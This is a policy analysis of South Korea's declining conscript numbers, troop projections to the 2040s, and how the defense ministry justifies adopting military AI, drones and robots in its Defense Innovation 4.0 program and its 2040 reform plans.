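# Population decline and the South Korean defense ministry's case for military AI

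## South Korea's conscript army and its fall below 500,000 troops

South Korea fills most of its armed forces by conscription, and decades of low birth rates have left fewer young men to call up. The Ministry of National Defense argues that artificial intelligence, drones and robots will have to take over part of the work that conscripts do now. The active-duty force fell from about 690,000 in the early 2000s to about 450,000 in 2025. Low birth rates explain only part of that fall, because for most of the period the ministry was also cutting the force deliberately, under a plan from the mid-2000s, and governments were shortening conscripts' terms of service.

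### Who serves, and for how long

Conscription dates from 1950. Every able-bodied man between 18 and 38 must serve, while women can join only as volunteers and only in the career ranks (Park, 2026, *Should women serve?*). Men take a physical examination at about 19, and most serve in their twenties. The current terms are 18 months in the Army and Marine Corps, 20 in the Navy and 21 in the Air Force (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). The Military Service Act sets longer terms, which Yang put at 24 months for the Army and 26 for the Navy (*Air Force Soldier Service Period Shortened by 1 Month Amendment Passed*).

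*데이터로 보는 병역자원*, a National Assembly Library data brief (손 and 황, 2023), reports that 207,508 of the 248,361 men examined for conscription in 2022 passed as fit for active duty. Most of the others went to supplementary service, which is outside the active force.

Career personnel are the officers and the noncommissioned officers (NCOs), who rank between conscripts and commissioned officers. A man who applies and qualifies can serve as an NCO, initially for four years, or as an officer, initially for three. Few do, because compulsory service as a conscript lasts only 18 months and involves no selection. Even so, the career share of the standing force rose from 27.6% in 2012 to 39.5% in 2022, mainly because the number of conscripts fell.

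### Why headcount matters in Seoul

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice, and North Korea still had about 1.2 million people on active duty in 2022, according to a South Korean defense ministry estimate cited in *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (Kim, Reuters, 2025). To defend against an army of that size, South Korea keeps soldiers on the fence line south of the Demilitarized Zone. It also has ports, airfields and a long coast to guard.

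South Korea has always relied on more than troop numbers for its defense. Its 2025 defense budget of more than 61 trillion won (about $44 billion) was larger than the estimated size of North Korea's economy, and the country is allied with the United States. Kim notes that the military has cited its improved capabilities to justify shorter terms of service.

### The fall in numbers

The 690,000 figure comes from the ministry's 2004 Defense White Paper, as reported in DefenceTalk's 2005 news article *South Korean army to be streamlined*. Later White Papers, tabulated by 손 and 황, put the force at 639,000 in 2012 and about 500,000 in 2022, a drop of 22% (손 and 황 mistakenly print 28%). The decline was entirely in the Army, which went from 506,000 soldiers to 365,000, while the Navy and Marine Corps together grew slightly and the Air Force stayed at 65,000.

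The force fell below 500,000 for the first time in 2022, according to a December 2023 Korea Times report, *S. Korea's low birth rate poses challenges to military conscription*. By 2025 it had fallen to about 450,000, a level that the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), which advises the ministry, had not expected until 2033.

| Year | Standing force | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | about 690,000 | White Paper, in DefenceTalk |
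| 2012 | 639,000 | White Paper, in 손 and 황 |
| 2016 | 625,000 | White Paper, in 손 and 황 |
| 2018 | 599,000 | White Paper, in 손 and 황 |
| 2019 | about 563,000 | Kim |
| 2020 | 555,000 | White Paper, in 손 and 황 |
| 2022 | just under 500,000 | The Korea Times |
| 2025 | about 450,000 | Kim |

The figures around 2019 do not quite match. According to Yang's *Standing Military Forces to be Reduced by 80,000 by 2022*, the ministry gave the current strength as 579,000 in June 2020, which is higher than Kim's figure for 2019. The ministry was probably counting authorized posts, while Kim's figure counts people in uniform, though this is not explicit in either account.

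The split of the 450,000 between career personnel and conscripts is also uncertain. Yi's career share of about 40% implies roughly 180,000 career personnel and 270,000 conscripts. But The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) gives a figure of 220,000 conscripts in 2025. That would leave 230,000 career personnel, which is implausible for a force that is short of NCOs.

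The ministry itself reported this shortage in 2025, telling Choo Mi-ae, a ruling-party member of parliament, that the military was 50,000 troops below the number adequate for defense readiness. Noncommissioned officers made up about 21,000 of the gap. Adding the shortfall to the military's troop count implies a benchmark of 500,000. Kim's account includes no analysis of why readiness requires that many troops, and the number was originally the target of a planned reduction.

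### How much of the fall was planned

In 2005 the defense minister, Yoon Kwang-ung, argued that the military's large size had kept South Korea from modernizing it. The reform bill that followed would cut the military from 680,000 to 500,000 troops by 2020, bring in advanced weapons and reduce dependence on US forces, as DefenceTalk's *Korea to slash armed forces to 500000 by 2020* reported before the vote. The National Assembly passed the bill in December 2006 as the National Defense Reform Act.

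Later governments changed the deadline more than the target. The 2014 plan aimed for 522,000 troops by 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul to curtail armed forces to 522,000 by 2022* (2014). The next revision, Defense Reform 2.0, restored the goal of 500,000, to be reached by 2022 from 618,000 in 2017, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). The early cuts were gradual. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) records a reduction of about 83,000 since 2006, made while the ministry was adding officers and NCOs. Most of the remaining cuts came on the ministry's schedule between 2018 and 2022, when the force shrank by about 25,000 a year, compared with about 17,000 a year since.

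양 (2022) of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a Seoul think tank, describes the 2006 reform in *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* as a response to a population cliff that planners expected around 2020. They intended to cut the number of corps and divisions, strengthen the remaining units, and replace the missing soldiers with advanced weapons. The 2014 plan also accounted for the falling birth rate. The ministry chose the size and timing of the cut, but it was preparing for a shortage it already foresaw.

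The ministry's 2022 planning paper, *국방혁신 4.0*, credited the reform with making a cumbersome military lighter but found that it had only limited success in substituting advanced forces for troop numbers.

Shorter service also reduced troop numbers. In 1953, conscripts in every branch served 36 months. Governments lengthened the term after a North Korean commando raid in 1968 and have mostly cut it since, usually to lighten the burden on young men. According to DefenceTalk's *Korea to cut mandatory military service by six months*, one plan to shorten the term was part of a package against low births and population aging, since it would give young people more time to study and work. The Army term was meant to drop in stages from 24 months to 18, starting in 2008. The government stopped at 21 months in 2011, after North Korea's attacks on the warship *Cheonan* and the island of Yeonpyeong, and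 resumed the reduction to 18 in 2018.

The last cut in service, from 21 months to 18, considerably reduced the number of troops. With the same yearly intake, a force has a sixth more conscripts in uniform if they serve 21 months instead of 18. For the 220,000 to 270,000 conscripts of 2025, that difference is roughly 37,000 to 45,000 soldiers, most of the 50,000 that the ministry says it lacks. A government willing to accept the political consequences could recover many of them by lengthening service again, even if births did not rise.

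The draft pool, the number of men who turn 20 in a given year, also shrank because of demographic change rather than policy. It fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, according to ministry data cited by Park, and Kim gives 230,000 for 2025. Examiners also passed a smaller share of the men they saw. The rate fell from about 91% in 2012 to 80% in 2018, then rose to 84% in 2022, according to 손 and 황. At the 2012 rate, some 19,000 more men would have qualified for active duty in 2022.

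The ministry's attempts to stop the decline are the clearest sign that it had become involuntary. The plan in 2020 was to reach 500,000 troops in 2022 and stay there, and at the end of 2023 the ministry again said that it would maintain 500,000. Yang's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* reports that the National Assembly Budget Office, which reviews spending for parliament, responded the following year that this would be difficult from 2025. By then the force had already been below 500,000 for two years.

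South Korea's military has shrunk by roughly 240,000 troops since the early 2000s. About 190,000 of those were cut under a declared policy of shrinking to 500,000. The ministry did not want to lose the other 50,000 or so, though the decision to shorten service in 2018 contributed heavily to that loss.

The shortage of NCOs is a somewhat different problem, because NCOs are volunteers. Applications for NCO posts fell by 28% between 2019 and 2022, from 48,384 to 34,869, while the draft pool fell by 23%. On those numbers, the smaller generation accounts for most of the drop in applicants, but not all of it. Yang reports that the military blames part of its trouble with junior officers on resentment at recent pay rises for conscripts. Heavy workloads and a rigid culture may also play a part.

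### What the law says about 500,000

Park writes that a law required the military to maintain 500,000 full-time troops and that the government repealed it in 2023, but both claims appear to be wrong.

Article 25 of the National Defense Reform Act, which 손 and 황 reprint, sets a target of about 500,000 standing troops by 2020, in step with changes to the military's structure. This meant a cut of some 180,000 from the force's size when the act passed, but the article sets no minimum. The pace can vary because interim targets must take account of the North Korean threat and of progress toward peace between the two Koreas, with a review every three years.

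Article 25 was not repealed in 2023 either. 손 and 황 printed it as current law on 22 November of that year, three years after its deadline had passed. They also listed two bills then before the Assembly. The government's bill would have moved the deadline to 2022. The other, from the lawmaker Han Ki-ho, would have removed the deadlines and numbers altogether, and could later have been mistaken for a repeal. The ministry's statistical yearbook, *2025 국방통계 연보* (2025), lists the act among the laws in force at the end of 2024 and dates its latest amendment to 13 December 2022. The table of contents for that version, published under the name of the Ministry of National Defense (2022), includes Article 25 and marks a repealed article, Article 21, as "deleted". These sources do not show whether the Assembly changed the act in 2025 or 2026.

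In June 2026 the ministry added to the confusion with another figure of 500,000, announcing that it would cut its personnel from 560,000 to about 500,000 by 2040. As 임 (2026) makes clear in *현역병 ‘4→3계급’ 축소... 국방부, 64년 만의 군 인력 구조 대수술*, that figure is total defense manpower, which includes civilian staff. If the ministry met this goal, it would have well under 500,000 soldiers.

### Defense Innovation 4.0

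Defense Innovation 4.0 is the program that ties these troop numbers to AI. The ministry conceived it in 2022, and the ministry's *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획* (2022) presents it as defense policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol's government. The name refers both to the "fourth industrial revolution" and to the program being the fourth big defense plan, after those of 1988, 1998 and 2006. The Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0*, an English summary, divides the work into five areas: countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles; military strategy and operating concepts; AI-based core forces; military structure and training; and the system for defense research and for acquiring new weapons. The 2022 planning paper also listed five areas, but it gave the technology base its own area and put the North's nuclear weapons under advanced forces. Under military structure, the ministry also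 planned to estimate the size of the future standing force.

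## Projections of draft-age men and troop numbers

Nearly all the men South Korea will conscript before the mid-2040s are already alive, so forecasters can count the future draft pool. Troop numbers are harder to forecast because they also depend on how many men pass the medical examination, how long conscripts serve and how many people choose a military career.

### From births to conscripts

The number of conscripts serving at any time is roughly the yearly intake multiplied by the length of service in years. If 100,000 men enlist each year and each serves 18 months, the force has about 150,000 conscripts.

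The defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, made a forecast of this kind in April 2026. As The Korea Times reported, Ahn said that the 118,000 births of 2023 would mean around 160,000 conscripts under the current system, down from 220,000 in 2025. The 118,000 must be boys only, because the total for both sexes that year was about 230,000, according to Kim (2024), in *Just 230,000 babies were born in South Korea in 2023*. If 90% of the boys enlist and serve 1.5 years each, the result is close to Ahn's:

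118,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 159,000

The 90% rate is an assumption chosen to reproduce Ahn's number, and it looks high. About 80% of men now enter active service and roughly another 10% enter supplementary service, according to The Korea Times' *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (2026), an interview with Hong So-young, head of the Military Manpower Administration, the conscription agency. At 80%, the boys born in 2023 would supply about 142,000 conscripts. A 90% rate would make sense if the government abolished supplementary service and moved all those men into active service. Hong says the coming reform plan will scale back or abolish supplementary service. The forecast is also for a distant year, 2043, when boys born in 2023 turn 20.

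Ahn's figure of 220,000 conscripts for 2025 is the outlier, since the force's 40% career share implies about 270,000. The figure was most likely the number of men aged 20, which interior ministry data in the Hong interview put at about 224,000 in 2025. (The article describes them as men "in their 20s", but a single year's age group is about that size.) If 80% of them serve 18 months, there would be about 269,000 conscripts, close to the number the career share implies.

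Ahn's 2025 number may instead be the number of recruits the military needs each year. Asia Business Daily's *The Number of Soldiers Has Decreased... But There Are Too Many Generals* reports that a force of 500,000 needs 220,000 recruits a year. On either reading, Ahn compared one year's men in 2025 with all the conscripts serving in the 2040s, which makes the decline look too small. Ahn's two numbers imply a fall of 27%, while a like-for-like comparison, from 269,000 conscripts to 142,000, gives 47%.

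### The draft pool to 2043

The ministry has published several series for the draft pool of men aged 20, and the table compares three of them. The third comes from the ministry's June 2026 reform seminar, as reported by 조 (2026) in *유영하 "여성 징병제 도입 논의 시작해야"*.

| Year | 2022 planning paper | English summary of Defense Innovation 4.0 | June 2026 seminar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | – | – | 332,000 |
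| 2021 | 290,000 | about 290,000 | – |
| 2022 | – | 257,000 | 257,000 |
| 2030 | 244,000 | – | – |
| 2035 | 227,000 | 230,000 | 228,000 |
| 2040 | 135,000 | 130,000 | – |
| 2043 | – | – | 120,000 |

Most of the differences between the series come from the choice of years. In its English summary, the Ministry of National Defense uses two starting points, 290,000 for 2021 and 257,000 for 2022. The three values for 2035 are close enough that they could be one estimate, rounded or slightly updated. The values for 2040 differ by slightly more than ordinary rounding would explain, but a difference of 5,000 men changes the number of conscripts by only about 6,000.

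The projected percentage decline in draft-age men depends on the starting year. 송 (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, gives a fall of 64%, which is correct for 2019 to 2043. But 75,000 of that 212,000-man decline had already occurred by 2022, and the fall from 2022 to 2043 is 53%.

송 also describes the future as an era of 120,000 conscripts, but warns that fewer men than that will be available to enlist because some fail the examination, do alternative service or become officers. This is right about each year's intake, but more than 120,000 conscripts would be serving at once because each serves for 18 months. At the present enlistment rate of 80%, 96,000 of the 120,000 men would enlist each year, and about 144,000 would be serving at once.

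The decline has also been very uneven. Yang reports that the National Assembly Budget Office counted 435,000 men aged 20 in 2001 and 323,000 in 2008. The interior ministry's figure for 2015 is higher, at 371,000. The number then fell steeply to 257,000 in 2022. Estimates for 2025 range from the interior ministry's 224,000 to the Budget Office's 239,000, and neither account explains the difference.

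After that, the pool hardly shrinks for a decade. The projection for 2030 is 244,000, which is higher than either estimate for 2025, and the 2035 figure is about the same as today's. Based on figures in the ministry's 2022 planning paper, the pool then shrinks by 92,000 men, or about 40%, between 2035 and 2040. If 80% of men serve 18 months, the military would have about 110,000 fewer conscripts at any one time.

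Sources date the same decline in draft-age men differently. The paper expects what it calls the second demographic cliff from 2035. KIDA projects that the pool will fall below 220,000 from 2036, according to Asia Business Daily. Hong told lawmakers in October 2026 that the plunge would come after 2037, with the pool below 150,000 after 2040, Park reports.

All the figures up to 2043 cover children already born at the time of the latest series. The Budget Office's projection of 119,000 for 2045 is less certain because it dates from 2024, before those boys were born in 2025.

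The number of young men is unlikely to make the force shrink much between now and 2035, so any decline will mostly have other causes.

### Projections for 2038 and 2040

The 2022 planning paper projected a standing force of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040 if the conscription system stayed as it was. The paper includes no calculation, but simple arithmetic gives a total within that range. If 80% of an annual pool of 135,000 men serve for 18 months, there are 162,000 conscripts at any time. Adding 200,000 career personnel makes 362,000.

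Other authors have used the same range. The Budget Office repeated it in 2024, and Yang Uk (2025), in *대선 단골공약 모병제 도입 논란*, expects about 350,000 troops in the 2040s. These estimates are probably not independent.

KIDA's study is more explicit about its assumptions. Cho Kwan-ho, a senior research fellow there, published it in July 2023. Cho started from the registered population and survival rates to estimate how many men would turn 20 each year. The simulation then held the rest of the system constant, as 손 and 황 describe:

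- Army conscripts serve 18 months.
- There are always 200,000 career personnel.
- Examiners pass 87% of men for active duty, leaving out those they send for re-examination.
- About 13,000 men a year go to full-time reserve posts, which let soldiers live at home, or transfer to supplementary service.

The force had 480,000 people at the end of 2022, against an authorized strength of 500,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shrinking Military Forces... Defense Industry Bears Heavy Burden in Advanced Weapon Development*. Lee (2023), in *Can Korea tackle shrinking military manpower?*, reports that Cho expected it to average 470,000 over the following ten years and then fall to 396,000 by 2038. Conscripts would make up 196,000 of the 2038 force, so career personnel would outnumber them. That conscript total implies an intake of about 131,000 a year.

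### Why the force reached 450,000 early

According to Yi, KIDA expected the force to fall to around 450,000 in 2033, but it had already reached that size by 2025. That was about 20,000 below Cho's ten-year average of 470,000.

Births cannot be the reason, because the men who turned 20 in 2025 were born in 2005 and Cho could count them in the population register.

The gap of 20,000 between Cho's average of 470,000 and the actual force of 450,000 seems to be almost entirely in the career ranks. Cho assumed 200,000 career personnel, which leaves 270,000 conscripts. The actual force also had about 270,000 conscripts, but only about 180,000 career personnel. This split is approximate because the 40% career share is rounded, and each percentage point represents 4,500 people. The difference in career personnel fits the ministry's report that NCOs made up about 21,000 of its troop shortfall.

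The assumed fitness rate was also slightly optimistic. By Cho's measure, examiners passed about 86% of men in 2022, not the assumed 87%. For a draft pool the size of 2025's, one percentage point amounts to about 3,400 conscripts, too few to explain much of the projection's error.

The military is also struggling to recruit officers and NCOs. 손 and 황 report that applications for two of the main routes to becoming an officer fell by 46.5% between 2017 and 2022, to 12,359. In 2026 the Army commissioned only 78% of the officers it wanted from its university training program, even though it had lowered the target by about 500 in four years (오, 2026, *ROTC 임관 충족률 78%, 부사관은 계획의 절반… 초급간부 '양성 절벽'*). The intake of new NCOs was about half the planned number for the third year running.

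Medical students are an extreme case. They can serve 36 months as military doctors or 18 months as ordinary conscripts. 조 reports that the number choosing to serve as conscripts rose from 150 in 2020 to 2,838 by August 2025. The shorter term and better pay and conditions for conscripts probably contributed. Each student who makes this choice still counts as a soldier, but for half as long, and the military loses a doctor.

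김 (2026), in *“이등병 사라진다”…근본부터 확 바뀌는 한국 군대*, puts the present active force at about 480,000, to be cut to about 350,000 by 2040. The 480,000 is probably the number of authorized posts, since as a troop count it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's report that it was 50,000 troops short in 2025. If it were the actual troop count, KIDA's forecast would look much better.

Holding career personnel at 200,000 was a reasonable simplification in 2023, when the actual number was close to that, but the later projections also depend on it. With 180,000 career personnel, Cho's projection for 2038 falls from 396,000 to 376,000, and the reproduced estimate for 2040 falls from 362,000 to 342,000, below the ministry's range. The official projections may therefore be too high, even if their figures for young men are correct.

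### What the government can still change

Hong called the decline in eligible men "a completely predetermined future" and complained that there had been no comprehensive response. Apart from deaths and migration, the number of eligible men is already settled, but the number of soldiers is not.

The table shows roughly how several changes would affect the number of conscripts in 2043. It starts from a pool of 120,000 men, of whom 80% serve 18 months, which gives 144,000 conscripts.

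| Change | Conscripts gained or lost |
| --- | --- |
| Draft orphans and North Korean defectors | at most 1,400 more |
| Enlist one more man in every hundred | 1,800 more |
| Enlist the 10% now in supplementary service | 18,000 more |
| Lengthen service to 24 months | 48,000 more |
| Shorten service to 10 months | 64,000 fewer |
| Draft women on the same terms as men | about 134,000 more |

Looser fitness standards would add few soldiers, and some of them would be discharged early. Yang reports that the share of examined men with a mental health diagnosis rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2023. Psychiatric discharges also rose, from 1,902 in 2014 to 2,539 in 2022, when they were half of all discharges. Drafting more borderline cases would probably increase psychiatric discharges further.

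Lengthening service would add more troops than any other change to a men-only draft, but experts disagree about whether a government could do it. Kim Yeoul-soo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs told Lee that a longer term was feasible and relatively easy. Yang Uk considers it impossible in a democracy. The record since the 1990s favors Yang Uk's view. The government did stop a planned cut partway in 2011, but that is much easier than adding months to a term young men already expect to serve. A modest extension would also not restore the force to its former size. Conscripts would have to serve for about 37 months, slightly longer than in 1953, to keep 500,000 troops in 2043 with 200,000 of them in the career ranks.

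Political pressure favors shorter service. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed selective enlistment, which would let draftees serve either 10 months as a conscript or 36 months as an NCO. Yang Uk calculates that if most men chose the short term, the force would lose 120,000 troops and fall below 300,000 in the 2040s. The 120,000 figure is right for today's intake of about 180,000 conscripts a year. With the smaller intake of the 2040s, the loss would be closer to 65,000 to 70,000, which is still enough to bring a force of 350,000 below 300,000. Men who chose the NCO track would offset some of the loss by serving twice as long as conscripts do now.

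Drafting women would have the largest effect by far. The estimate in the table assumes that women would pass and serve at the same rate as men, which nobody has tested. Hong says that neither the conscription agency nor the ministry is officially considering drafting women, although six in ten adults supported it in an August 2026 poll by the Reform Institute, a think tank tied to a party that favors the idea. The Constitutional Court upheld the men-only draft in 2023 but noted that lawmakers might have to consider conscripting both sexes. *South Korea's female conscription debate tests the military's ability to adapt* (Ryu, 2026) lists officer shortages, inadequate facilities and weak protection for victims of abuse as obstacles. More conscripts of either sex would add to the shortage of career personnel, because they need more officers and NCOs to train and lead them.

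Women's share of the career ranks nearly doubled between 2012 and 2022, but only to 8.8%, so the military may be able to recruit more women as volunteers without changing the draft.

### Why more births will not help in time

South Korea's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman can expect to have over her lifetime, fell from 4.53 in 1970 (국회도서관, the National Assembly Library) to 0.78 by 2022 (The Korea Times, 2023). It had risen to 0.93 in April 2026.

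The fertility rate of 0.93 is for a single month and may not hold for the year. Even if it does, it will enlarge the draft pool only modestly. The rate is about a fifth higher than in 2022, and raising a pool of 120,000 men by the same proportion gives about 143,000, still far below the 228,000 expected in 2035.

The larger problem is the delay between birth and military service. The ministry's current plan ends in 2040, but boys born in 2026 will not become liable for service until they turn 18 in 2044, and they will not turn 20 until 2046.

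## How the ministry argues from population decline to AI

The Ministry of National Defense set out its reasoning most fully in the 2022 planning paper for Defense Innovation 4.0. The paper covers the whole program in eight pages, but its case about soldiers comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. After 2035 the draft pool will collapse, and without drastic change the military will be left with gaps in its fighting strength.
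2. The reforms since 2006 made the military smaller but did little to replace the lost numbers with better weapons.
3. Manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units work with AI-based drones and robots, can make a smaller force workable.

The ministry concludes that South Korea has to become an AI-based military. Its English summary calls the program "not an option but a must".

The draft pool is almost certain to collapse. The ministry says in the paper that past reform, which was gradual and covered every field of defense at once, was too slow to keep up with fast-changing technology. Defense Innovation 4.0 is supposed to take on fewer tasks and buy weapons through a faster process.

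This diagnosis may be right, but it gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. The 2006 reform also relied on advanced weapons to replace missing soldiers, so accepting the ministry's judgment of it raises the question of why the substitution will work this time. Faster purchasing only partly answers that question.

The claim that machines can make a smaller force workable has the least support. The paper lists it among the expected benefits, along with fewer wartime casualties and lower costs. The ministry doesn't estimate how many soldiers a drone or robot would replace. It does recognize that people still fight wars and that technology has to suit those people, and it recommends combat experiments to gather data.

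In the English summary, the ministry goes further. Under expected effects, it promises to "resolve the problem of manpower shortage" by moving to a structure "with reduced manpower". This plan closes the gap between the troops the military needs and the troops it has by lowering the number it needs. But the ministry made the promise before it had estimated that number, a task still on the program's list.

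On a more modest version of the argument, if the force is going to shrink anyway, a small force with good drones and sensors is better than one without them. This version is easier to defend because it only requires the machines to be useful, but it does not show that the smaller force would be big enough to defend the country.

### Is population the main reason?

The ministry would almost certainly want AI weapons even if South Korea had plenty of young men. In the 2022 paper, the ministry points to the United States and other advanced militaries that are already adopting AI, drones and robots, and warns of falling behind them. The United States has no draft, so a shortage of conscripts can't be its reason for adopting these technologies.

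The English summary lists four challenges, and only one is the shrinking number of draft-age men. The others are North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, instability caused by the rivalry between the United States and China, and changes in warfare together with competition over technology. The 2022 paper adds the possibility that defense budgets will grow more slowly. The paper introduces only one of the program's five areas of work, military structure and management, as a response to population decline.

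The ministry also has an industrial motive. In the English summary, it sees the rising status of South Korea's arms makers as an opportunity and hopes that defense technology will become a "new growth engine" for the country. The domestic drone industry is also one of the four priorities of the drone policy it announced in June 2026, according to *Korea overhauls UAV command structure, plans drone training for all soldiers* (Bahk, 2026). Ahn, the defense minister, justified that policy by pointing to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones had changed the fighting.

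Officials do not always put population decline first among their reasons. Speaking to reporters in April 2026, Ahn began with the demographic cliff and cited drone warfare as another key factor, The Korea Times reported. At a reform seminar on 9 June, he started with recent wars and the combat experience that North Korea is gaining from Russia's war in Ukraine. He raised the demographic cliff later, as something to keep in mind when redesigning the force, according to Herald Business. In his Armed Forces Day speech of 1 October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung put technology first and called the shortage of draft-age men "another challenge". Lee mentioned arms exports as a national achievement, not as a reason for adopting AI.

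The order of points in a speech is weak evidence, but some of the spending is consistent with the same conclusion. Herald Business' *Defense Security Command overhaul, service academy merger under review* puts the 2026 budget for the "three-axis system", which is meant to detect, intercept and respond to North Korean missiles, at 8.8 trillion won, 21.3% more than in 2025. Little of it substitutes for soldiers, and South Korea would want missile defenses however many conscripts it had.

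Population decline explains much about how the ministry wants to organize people, but much less about its weapons. It is the main reason the ministry plans a smaller force with more career soldiers and wants to use AI to watch the border with fewer guards.

Lee combined the two lines of reasoning in August 2026. With births so low, he said, keeping a military centered on manpower and infantry was "neither feasible nor desirable" (Yi, 2026, *Lee pushes for 'selective enlistment' to build smart, strong armed forces*). His claim about feasibility rests on population decline, but his claim that such a military is undesirable would still apply if births recovered.

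### The same remedy under three presidents

The ministry was already proposing technology and career soldiers as a remedy before Defense Innovation 4.0. In its 2018 White Paper, under President Moon Jae-in, it planned to use both to make up for the cut in conscripts' service, which was the government's own choice. The 2020 White Paper described a change from a "troop-intensive" military to one based on technology and centered on experienced career personnel.

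Moon's government was also thinking about the longer term. According to 양 (Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, writing in Korean), it had already recognized the population cliff of the 2040s and begun to plan manned-unmanned teaming as the answer. Yang Uk describes a ministry roadmap with three stages:

- By 2023, AI would help surveillance systems analyze images and other intelligence.
- By 2027, semi-autonomous combat systems, such as unmanned vehicles and boats, would combine recognition with judgment.
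- From 2028, fully autonomous systems would also make decisions.

Yang Uk estimates that a new weapon takes about ten years to reach units and be put to use. If so, planners who expect a collapse after 2035 have good reason to start in the early 2020s. Yang Uk also thinks that neither AI nor unmanned systems will work without a reliable high-capacity communications network.

Lee Jae Myung proposed a similar plan as a candidate in December 2021, well before he became president. He promised to cut the number of conscripts to 150,000 within one presidential term and to build a "smart military", as Koo reported in *Lee Jae-myung*. That term would have ended in 2027, eight years before the ministry expects the draft pool to collapse. Lee justified the plan by saying that a high-technology force needs specialists.

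After Lee took office in June 2025, the ministry dropped the name Defense Innovation 4.0 from its main reform plan but kept most of the reasoning. A task force that first met in September 2025 discussed a new military structure for 2040, citing both declining manpower and the opportunity AI offered, according to Asia Economy's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*.

So the remedy has stayed much the same while the problem it is meant to solve has varied, which makes it less likely that population decline led the ministry to AI. The argument could still be correct, since a policy officials wanted for other reasons may also be a sensible response to having fewer soldiers.

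### The 2040 reform

The ministry presented its new plan at the 9 June seminar and reported it to Lee on 5 August 2026. Total defense manpower would fall from about 560,000 to 500,000 by 2040, and the conscript share of the standing force would drop from 60% to 37%. NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) puts the current standing force at about 450,000 and the planned cut at about 100,000.

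김 instead reports a cut of 130,000. Both accounts lead to a force of about 350,000, but 김 starts from 480,000, which is probably the number of authorized posts. Measured by people actually serving, the cut is about 100,000. A third number, 60,000, is the fall in total defense manpower, which 오 (2026), in *64년 만의 병 계급 대수술…'3계급 전환'·병력 50만 구조로 간다*, describes as the overall number of troops. That description makes the planned cut in soldiers look smaller than it is.

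The ministry has not published a full breakdown, but the reported totals and percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Now | 2040 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscripts | 270,000 | 130,000 | −140,000 |
| Career personnel | 180,000 | 220,000 | +40,000 |
| **Standing force** | **450,000** | **350,000** | **−100,000** |
| Civilian staff and standing reservists | 110,000 | 150,000 | +40,000 |
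| **Total defense manpower** | **560,000** | **500,000** | **−60,000** |

The row for civilians and reservists is the least certain. If the 560,000 also counts authorized posts, the ministry has about 80,000 civilians and reservists now and would need to add 70,000.

A standing force of 350,000 is at the bottom of the range that the ministry projected in 2022 if conscription stayed unchanged. The plan therefore accepts the shrinkage but changes the mix of conscripts and NCOs. Under the present system, the 2040 draft pool could supply about 160,000 conscripts, some 30,000 more than the plan calls for. The ministry wants some of those men to serve longer, as NCOs.

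Machines are only one of the planned substitutes for conscripts. 김 reports that civilians would take over some administration, logistics and training, and that the military would expand its standing reserve. Ahn also wants private contractors to guard more rear-area bases and the Coast Guard to take over coastal surveillance. The ministry estimates that about 40,000 additional civilians and reservists would offset part of the loss of 100,000 troops, but this somewhat overstates their contribution because standing reservists serve part-time.

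The cuts would come in three stages, ending in 2030, 2035 and 2040. A ministry official told NewsTomato that steep reductions under earlier reforms had caused difficulties, so the military would make these more gradually. The Army would keep its current structure of corps, divisions and brigades but merge some corps. The ministry also plans to reduce the number of conscript ranks from four to three, because an 18-month term leaves little time to pass through them all. It may add a fifth NCO rank to ease the promotion backlog.

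Lee had not approved the plan by early October 2026. According to 김, the ministry still had to complete its internal procedures and get the defense reform committee's consent before submitting the plan to the president. The task force had originally aimed to finish in June, and by April Ahn expected presidential approval in the third or fourth quarter. The official quoted by NewsTomato said the ministry would be able to disclose details such as the rate of the cuts once the president approved the plan.

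### Drone targets

The ministry aims to have about 30 times today's drone strength by 2040. 송 reports that the ministry has not disclosed how many drones it has now or how many it wants, so outsiders cannot check the target or measure progress toward it.

The ministry plans to begin fielding short-range reconnaissance drones and small attack drones in earnest in 2028, and to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030. It also wants to deploy K-LUCAS, a long-range attack drone meant to strike air defenses and distant targets, before 2030.

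A separate project, "500,000 drone warriors", aims to teach every service member to operate a drone. The number is the military's nominal size. According to Bahk, the ministry is buying about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and plans to have around 60,000 by 2029, or roughly one per squad. The 2026 budget for this is 33 billion won, or about 2.9 million won per drone. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* (2026) reports that Ahn first announced 110,000 drones by 2029 and that the ministry later revised the figure.

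Most of these purchases would make soldiers more effective without reducing the number needed. An infantryman who learns to fly a drone still serves in the infantry, and an official told Bahk that troops should use drones as they use personal firearms. To need fewer soldiers, the military would have to use machines that take over whole jobs, such as watching a fence or carrying supplies.

Drones also create work, including piloting, maintenance, intelligence analysis and keeping communications running (송, 2026, *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*). Conscripts who leave after 18 months are poorly suited to many of these jobs, which is a large part of why the ministry wants more NCOs.

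### Selective enlistment

Lee wants to recruit those NCOs through selective enlistment. The version Yi described in June 2026 kept conscription, with terms of 10 months for conscripts and 36 months for NCOs, and offered the NCOs better pay and benefits.

The ministry wanted 50,000 technical NCOs to operate advanced weapons but was reluctant to shorten service for everyone else. In April, Ahn described the system as a path for conscripts to become professional NCOs during their service. By late June, the ministry was considering NCO terms of four to five years, according to Herald Business' *Service terms of four to five years under review*.

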